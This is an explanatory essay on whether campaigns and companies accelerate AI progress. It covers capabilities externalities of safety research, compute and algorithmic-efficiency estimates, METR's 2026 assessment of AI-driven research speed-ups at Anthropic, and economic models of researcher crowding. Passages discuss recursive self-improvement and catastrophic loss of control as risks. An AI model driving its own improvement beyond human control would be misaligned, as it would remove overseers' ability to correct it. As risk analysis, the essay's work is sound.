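# Does pushing for faster AI speed up AI research, and who has to prove it?

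## What people mean by accelerating AI capabilities

Accelerating AI capabilities means bringing forward the date at which AI systems can do a given task, such as writing reliable software or carrying out scientific research unaided. People who worry about the risks of powerful AI mostly use the phrase as an accusation. They direct it at movements that campaign for faster development, companies that train ever more capable models, and safety researchers whose methods happen to make AI products better. Hobbhahn and Räuker, who wrote about the disagreement among people concerned with AI safety, loosely define acceleration as everything that increases the pace of AI development. This definition can include a research paper, a funding round or a repealed law, however small the effect.

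Capabilities research is work that enables AI systems to do more, whatever its motive. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, includes among its examples making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms that train them. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. Much of it is called alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals people want them to have. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and also the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

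Capabilities research is defined by what the work does and safety research by what it is for, so a single project can be both. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This is a safety method to the extent that raters mark down harmful or dishonest answers. But raters also mark down wrong or useless answers. Users prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), so training on their preferences can amount to making the model smarter.

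In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this overlap in test scores. They compared chat models' general capability scores, calculated from a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the models' scores on two tests of how well people like their answers. The correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the scores for pleasing people tracked general ability about as closely as one capability test tracks another. A correlation across models doesn't show whether RLHF made any of them more capable, but it does mean that a company can probably raise its score on such a safety test just by building a stronger model.

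A capabilities externality is an unintended gain in capability from work done for another purpose, such as safety. The size of the gain depends on the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of making models more truthful, which can mean making them more accurate, better calibrated (so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right) or more honest. More accuracy makes a model more capable, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They do not regard capability as bad in itself, since a smarter model may avoid accidents but may also do more damage if someone misuses it.

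### How companies make a frontier model

Anthropic names three main ingredients of AI progress: training data, computing power and better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers combine them. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, largely from the internet. They then pretrain a neural network, which is a program made of many simple connected units. The network processes the data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

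Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or, for mathematics and code, from checking whether the answer is right. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For years most of the gains came from larger pretraining runs, but since early 2025 more have come from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

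### Why speed came to count as a harm

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, starts *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* from the premise that safety progress takes time. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure that the next generation of systems will not be catastrophic, and if they never get it, they will eventually build one that is. AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves, and Carlsmith hopes they will, but how long they had would still matter. On this view, anyone who brings the next generation forward takes time away from the people trying to make it safe.

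Institutions need time as well, and few legislatures move as fast as AI capabilities do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI, because capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects on society comes in slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the same complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He observes that only four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI companies.

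None of this persuades someone who thinks catastrophic loss of control over AI is a fantasy, and Carlsmith sets that objection aside. He grants that slowing down has its own dangers. It could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or cede ground to authoritarian governments. It could also build up an overhang, meaning unused potential (such as spare chips or undiscovered uses of a model) that somebody later puts to use, causing a sudden jump in capabilities.

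Still, many safety researchers concluded that they should not advance capabilities, and this became a norm. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had used its first Claude model for safety research in 2022 before offering it to the public. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, and *What could be more topical on the EAF* criticises it for this change.

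MIRI's Nate Soares stated the norm most plainly in *Request stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). He called advancing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked people who did so directly and for its own sake to stop. He exempted safety researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a side effect they regret. Some of his readers doubted that anyone could make this distinction. One argued that the tools safety researchers want for seeing inside a model and checking what it is doing are also the debugging tools engineers want for improving it. Another replied that the question is empirical and could be tested by measuring a method's effect on both safety and general ability, to see whether general ability changes.

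The norm also has critics inside the safety community. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* distinguishes government rules that apply to everyone from the choice of worried individuals to stay out of AI. The essay argues that when only the worried withdraw, AI progress slows only slightly, while AI companies lose the staff who care most about the risks, safety researchers lose jobs and access to the best models, and warnings about AI lose the support of prominent AI scientists. The argument depends largely on the slowdown being minor, but the essay doesn't estimate how much time withdrawal gains.

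A commenter on the essay wrote that someone who invests in AI companies should ask what would happen if he were not there. Any such estimate has to answer that question. An act's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act, and it can be small even when the achievement is real. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. If Bell had never lived, the world would probably have had the telephone at about the same time. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company may likewise change little if someone equally good takes it, and rather more if nobody does.

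### Where people stand

Accelerationists think AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it down. The best-known group is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for speed because they expect automation to bring great wealth and cures that lengthen billions of lives. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

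At the other end, some people would stop or pause frontier development. Soares thinks that building a general AI before anyone understands how it works would kill everyone, but he also says humanity must build one eventually, so he wants development to stop for now. The most extreme proposals would shut down nearly all AI development with no end date.

Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development rather than stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, and adds that progress will still seem fast. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, makes a more cautious request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing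 down alone.

Others think that people can do little to change the speed of AI. Barnett and colleagues come close to this view when they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that inventors have often hit on the same device independently, and that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is quick by historical standards, but people who argue about acceleration are often arguing about weeks or months, so a two-year gap leaves room for someone's choices to matter. Barnett and colleagues concede that bans and rules can cause delay, and they end their essay with an invitation to help "accelerate the inevitable". They consider only the eventual outcome fixed. Drago rejects even that in *Technocalvinism*,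 a reply to them, and maintains that people can steer which technologies arrive first.

Hobbhahn and Räuker found that people concerned about AI risk disagree about acceleration. Some reject all of it, while others accept some for the sake of useful safety research. Another group wants safety-minded organisations to hold the most advanced technology themselves, so that they can decide who gets access to it. Hobbhahn and Räuker could not identify one view as clearly better than the rest.

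### Three separate questions

Most disputes about acceleration involve whether an act speeds up AI, by how much, and whether that is bad. A comment under Soares's request answers all three questions for a single case. A public document about GPT-4 described the work of ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The makers of AutoGPT, an early program that let the model pursue tasks on its own, read that document. The commenter thought ARC Evals may have given them the idea and so sped things up a little. He estimated the difference at no more than a few weeks, since plenty of others were building similar programs, and he judged the benefits of the testing to be strong. These are guesses, but he made them separately, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

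People often confuse the claim that some work speeds up AI only slightly with an argument for speeding it up. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, staff of the safety company Conjecture call it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, if one sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. They then criticise two arguments they regard as excuses. One comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that others would increasingly have adopted the method anyway, and that safety research contributes only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to make AI more capable. Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, objected in the comments that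 Christiano was claiming the effect is small, not arguing for advancing capabilities, and that nobody could reasonably use this claim to defend work done purely to advance them.

The second argument concerns overhangs. Christiano thought that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. This argument is about whether a speed-up is bad, so it could be right even if the speed-up were large. Conjecture's staff answer that finding unused abilities in existing models is just another way of advancing capabilities. They may be right that it speeds up AI, but that doesn't answer Christiano's concern that avoiding RLHF would make later progress more abrupt.

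Shah also suggested measuring the effect by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. If a new training method improves models as much as everyone else would have in two weeks, it has brought later systems forward by two weeks. Conjecture's staff suspect that small early gains grow into much larger ones. That dispute, at least, could be narrowed with a model of AI progress and some data.

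An accelerationist and a supporter of a ban may agree that a new company brings powerful AI forward by a year and still reach opposite conclusions about whether that is bad, so data on speed will not settle the question. They disagree about how dangerous the technology will be, how valuable it would be to get its benefits a year sooner, and often whether anyone would have used the extra year well.

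## What sets the speed of frontier AI progress

Anyone who claims that an act brought powerful AI forward by two weeks needs some idea of how far AI normally advances in two weeks. Most estimates start with compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the result effective compute. A company that doubles both should get roughly the model it would have got from four times the compute and the old algorithms. Companies increase compute by spending more on chips. Researchers find better algorithms mostly by running experiments, which also need chips, and AI systems now do part of that research.

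### Chips and money

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the AI chips sold each quarter provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, down from roughly sixfold annual growth in 2023. The supply of chips limits the industry as a whole, but companies split their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, so this figure doesn't describe any one training run. Capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, has risen faster. Epoch estimates that it grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expects this growth to slow.

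Revenue has grown faster than either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps to make the next model and bring in more revenue. But the frontier companies together can't use eight times the revenue to buy eight times as many chips while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. They can outbid other buyers for a while. After that, extra money probably raises prices more than capability, at least until chipmakers expand.

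### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. To measure how it changes, one needs a scale of capability that works across many years, and single tests don't provide one. A bad model and a terrible model both score zero on a hard test, and a few years later every new model gets full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale. They gave every model a capability *C*, every test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

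score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb as models improve. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues put it at the difficulty of an older test called WinoGrande.

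On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues did not give the program the models' release dates or compute use, so they did not build the steady rise into the estimates.

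They also checked the scale against time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The new scale predicted time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. It was worse at describing specialized models. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding test and fell short on a test that uses images, and a single number for capability can't capture that difference.

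To estimate efficiency gains, Ho and colleagues added data on each frontier model's training compute and estimated how much of the improvement in capability came from compute rather than better software. According to Epoch AI, where several of them work, developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. An earlier study led by Ho found a gain of about threefold a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining, so it missed most of the later gains from reinforcement learning.

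The rate of algorithmic progress can be used to roughly convert a new method's compute savings into time. A method that cuts training compute by a tenth is equivalent to about three weeks of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, or about five weeks at threefold. The rest of the field would match the method's benefits sooner than that because it is also adding chips.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures for a different quantity, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average across levels, weighted by the analyst's judgement, implies about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year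 is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so the 60-fold figure is weak evidence by itself.

There is still a good reason for the figures to differ. Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from frontier models, while the MIRI analysis tracks the fall in compute needed to repeat an existing result. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable. It can also copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, neither of which helps the company in front. The two analyses also use different capability scores, and MIRI's counts everything done after pretraining. At 16-fold a year, the method that saves a tenth of the compute is worth only two weeks of progress, and at 60-fold about nine days. Anyone claiming that a publication helped the frontier should use the slower rate, while the faster one is closer for claims that it helped the companies behind.

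Compute and algorithms are also harder to separate than multiplying their contributions suggests. Some new algorithms barely help small training runs but help large ones a great deal. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute in a small run and three-quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. Such a gain is partly due to the additional compute that made the larger run possible.

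### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of Ho's scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates that the best score on the index grew 90% faster over the two years to early 2026 than over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and to a wider shift among frontier companies towards reinforcement learning.

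A line through noisy data can bend by chance, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for that. Epoch's researchers tried eight curves on each of four measures of capability, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. To identify curves that fit only past data, they fitted each curve to the early data and scored its predictions for the following six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the process.

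Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact rate. It also can't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers began to use more compute to answer questions, do more reinforcement learning and train models to reason in writing.

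The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at these restricted conditions, but with only a year of earlier data, the test could also easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

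A change in training methods that spread through the frontier companies within about a year seems to have nearly doubled the pace of progress on the tasks that benchmarks cover best. Anyone who credits a law or a movement with faster progress since 2024 first has to subtract the effect of this change, or show that it would have come later without that law or movement.

### What slower growth in compute would do

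Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked the opposite question: how much later AI would reach certain milestones if compute grew more slowly. METR's time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, *A*. Efficiency improves according to a standard economic model of how ideas arise:

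d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help. When *β* is positive, ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. If *E* stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow down. If *E* grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Buying more chips therefore helps a company through both bigger training runs and better algorithms. If training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

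Under the proportional rule, if the algorithm is fixed, a given percentage increase in compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted 30 data points with an R² of 0.906, or 0.949 when they replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss. The gains flattened somewhat at the top of the range. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems fair for a test of two families.

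The forecast uses a reconstruction of OpenAI's past compute, based partly on its tax filings, and the company's own spending plans to 2030. Under those plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. As a result, the forecast date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI would reach them later, after more years of slow growth.

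Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits research, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that the assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without extra chips. In an appendix they add human researchers, and the results hold if growth in the workforce slows along with growth in compute. If AI instead supplied a great deal of extra labour while chip growth slowed, the results would not hold and the delays would be shorter.

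### Researchers, and AI doing their work

A company that wants more research can hire more people, but each added researcher contributes less when many work on the same problem at once, an effect called crowding. Some researchers wait for results they need from others, and some duplicate each other's discoveries. AI tools that make existing researchers faster avoid part of this problem because they add nobody new to coordinate with.

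How much AI tools speed up work is hard to measure with surveys. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were a threefold gain in the speed of their work from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in its value, depending on the question. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger, and gives reasons to doubt the size of both. The same participants recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and reported a twofold gain for March 2026.

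Counting output has problems too. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on research as a whole, accounting for the fact that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He concludes that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption that the code is as concise as before is easy to doubt, because coding agents can produce extra lines with little effort.

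### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a more direct measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR called the access unprecedented. It did not include trying out unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR never requested this.

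The method is close to Epoch's. METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. An outsider who watches only product launches would miss those models and see progress late.

Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. In simulations, Ho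 and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, but a year of real data from a single company has been harder to interpret.

Most of the METR team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a more concrete version of the finding, that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The baseline starts in March 2024, about when Epoch's index sped up. If both findings are right, Anthropic's acceleration came on top of the one in Epoch's index.

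METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no common view on the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR they saw signs that it soon might.

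Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which readers would want to compare with Ho's sixfold figure. The remaining benchmark scores support some acceleration much better than they support a doubling, since the low end of their range is close to no change.

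Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy for scaling up models, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing a precise measurement of acceleration would itself add to that acceleration. But a company unconcerned about AI risk would also want to keep these details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much safety motivated the redactions.

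METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion on that.

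### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic had published lower figures. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

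The difference matters because Anthropic has attached consequences to such numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Later estimates moved closer to METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. A similar document for a Haiku model, one of the company's smaller ones, put the speed-up at about 1.7 times, and newer internal models raise the estimate to roughly 1.9. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for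 dramatic acceleration. Its policy defines that threshold as capabilities advancing twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause.

Anthropic's employees gave a far larger number, but it was for the speedup in their own work. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, they estimated an average speedup of roughly 12-fold from Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

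### Why researchers could be ten times faster and progress only twice

The two numbers may be consistent. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how doubling progress could require researchers to work roughly ten times faster.

Effective compute grows through bigger training runs and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past growth and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of past growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. The required speedup approaches two as the algorithms' share rises. Cotra settles on a range of two to three.

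Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to hold the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times the labour, which she calls very uncertain.

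Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Doubling and tripling would take 8 and 27 times the labour if labour counted for only a third, but about three and five times if it counted for two-thirds. The poll result of 12 is close to her estimate, but a show of hands among people who build the product is weak support for it.

Cotra also distinguishes ten times the labour from ten times the staff. She compares the former to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. Because of crowding, a company that stopped using AI for research couldn't easily make up the loss by hiring.

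In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, no amount of extra labour would have sped up research. METR's estimate is evidence against that, although a sceptic could ask whether compute for experiments grew faster, since METR's firm statement is about training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a speed-up of about two from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, but he still finds it plausible that chips will become the limit a little later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

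Without such a limit, better AI would supply more research labour, which would produce better AI sooner. The extreme form of this loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. How close Anthropic is to it depends partly on how well its models do work that no computer can mark. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that capabilities kept growing exponentially on some of them. But when models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study next takes the same kind of judgement. While people remain better at it, much of the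 gain from faster experiments depends on whether they choose the right experiments.

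## How to estimate how much one group speeds up AI

The first step is to identify which input the group changed. It may have added researchers, money, chips or a better method, or changed the rules that companies work under. "Momentum" can't serve as the input, because nobody can say how much of it there was before. The next step is to estimate how much of the chosen input the field would have had without the group. The last step is to convert the difference between that estimate and the actual amount into a change in speed, and the change in speed into days.

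Suppose a movement persuades 100 engineers to work on frontier models. If 60 of them would have joined an AI company anyway, and another 20 took jobs that equally good people from outside the field would have filled, the movement has added 20 engineers, and the rest of the estimate should be based on that number.

### Crowding

Adding twenty engineers to a field of 2,000 people makes it 1% larger but, because of crowding, speeds it up by less than 1%. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers the factory hires, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

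Economists usually describe crowding with a power law:

speed = (researchers)^*λ*.

If *λ* (lambda) is 1, there is no crowding, and 10% more researchers make the field 10% faster. If *λ* is 0, extra researchers add nothing. If *λ* is 0.3, 10% more researchers make the field about 3% faster (1.1^0.3 ≈ 1.029), and doubling the number of researchers makes it about 23% faster.

A movement that adds 1% to the number of researchers therefore speeds up research by about 0.3%. Over five years, or 1,826 days, that puts the field five to six days ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

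The value of 0.3 matches Christiano's guess that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, given crowding and the importance of compute. Published estimates of *λ* vary a lot. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier economic studies and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values in studies that measured research by labour. It also found some evidence of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general.

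The closest thing to a measurement for software comes from a study of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record both its playing strength and the tests they run on proposed changes. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated *λ* for Stockfish at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But they measured input by the number of tests completed each day, so their estimate describes the effect of running more experiments, which may differ from the effect of adding more people.

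Erdil and colleagues also show why good estimates are rare. Over 66 years of data for the US economy, the number of researchers and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data can't separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find. The best fit for *λ* was 1.33, but the error was too large to rule out zero. Estimates for AI face a similar problem, since its researchers, chips and capabilities have all grown roughly exponentially at the same time.

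The right value of *λ* also depends on the size of the change. At *λ* = 0.4, a company with 1,000 researchers would do no better than one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The same value implies that 1,000 researchers do as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which sounds reasonable. A low *λ* can therefore be about right for adding a few per cent to a large field but badly wrong for comparing that field with a tiny one. Trammell makes the related objection that, under the formula, enough researchers could produce any speed, whereas in practice today's tools limit how many people can usefully work at once. He adds that there is little research on where that limit lies.

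### When the rest of the field is growing

The figure of five to six days is based on the rest of the field staying the same size, but the field has been growing very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A field that doubles every year grows by 1% in about five days. If a movement keeps the field 1% larger than it would otherwise be, the field is always the size it would otherwise have reached about five days later. Under the power law, its research can't get further ahead than that, whatever the value of *λ*. A low *λ* only makes the lead take longer to build up.

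| *λ* | Gain in speed from 1% more researchers | Days gained over five years if the field stays the same size | Days gained over five years if the field doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75% | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1% | 18.3 | 5.1 |

If the field stays the same size, the choice of *λ* changes the answer fivefold, but if it doubles every year, all the answers fall between about two and a half and five days. The workforce can't keep doubling for long, so the true answer for the next five years probably lies between the two columns.

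### When chips are the limit

A movement that brings in people doesn't bring in the chips they need for experiments. One way to account for this is to treat research effort as a weighted combination of researchers and chips. Whitfill and colleagues do this in an appendix, citing an estimate that researchers have a weight of 0.67 at OpenAI. At that weight, 1% more researchers yield 0.67% more research effort, before any crowding.

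Cunningham and colleagues describe how to estimate the weight from a company's accounts. A company that spends well shifts money towards whatever helps most, until another dollar helps as much when spent on researchers as on chips. At that point, an input's share of spending equals its weight. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, so the weight could be about a third, or half the OpenAI figure.

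If *λ* is 0.4 for research effort as a whole, 1% more researchers add about 0.27% to the speed at a weight of 0.67, and 0.13% at a weight of one-third. In a field of constant size, that is a gain of about five days or two and a half days, respectively, over five years. Christiano already allowed for compute in his guess of 3%, so starting from 0.3 and then deducting for chips counts the same limit twice.

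All of this assumes that more researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one input can readily replace the other.

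But frontier models also grew over the period, so a realistic experiment needed far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the scale of the frontier instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and a movement that brought in only people would not speed up AI at all.

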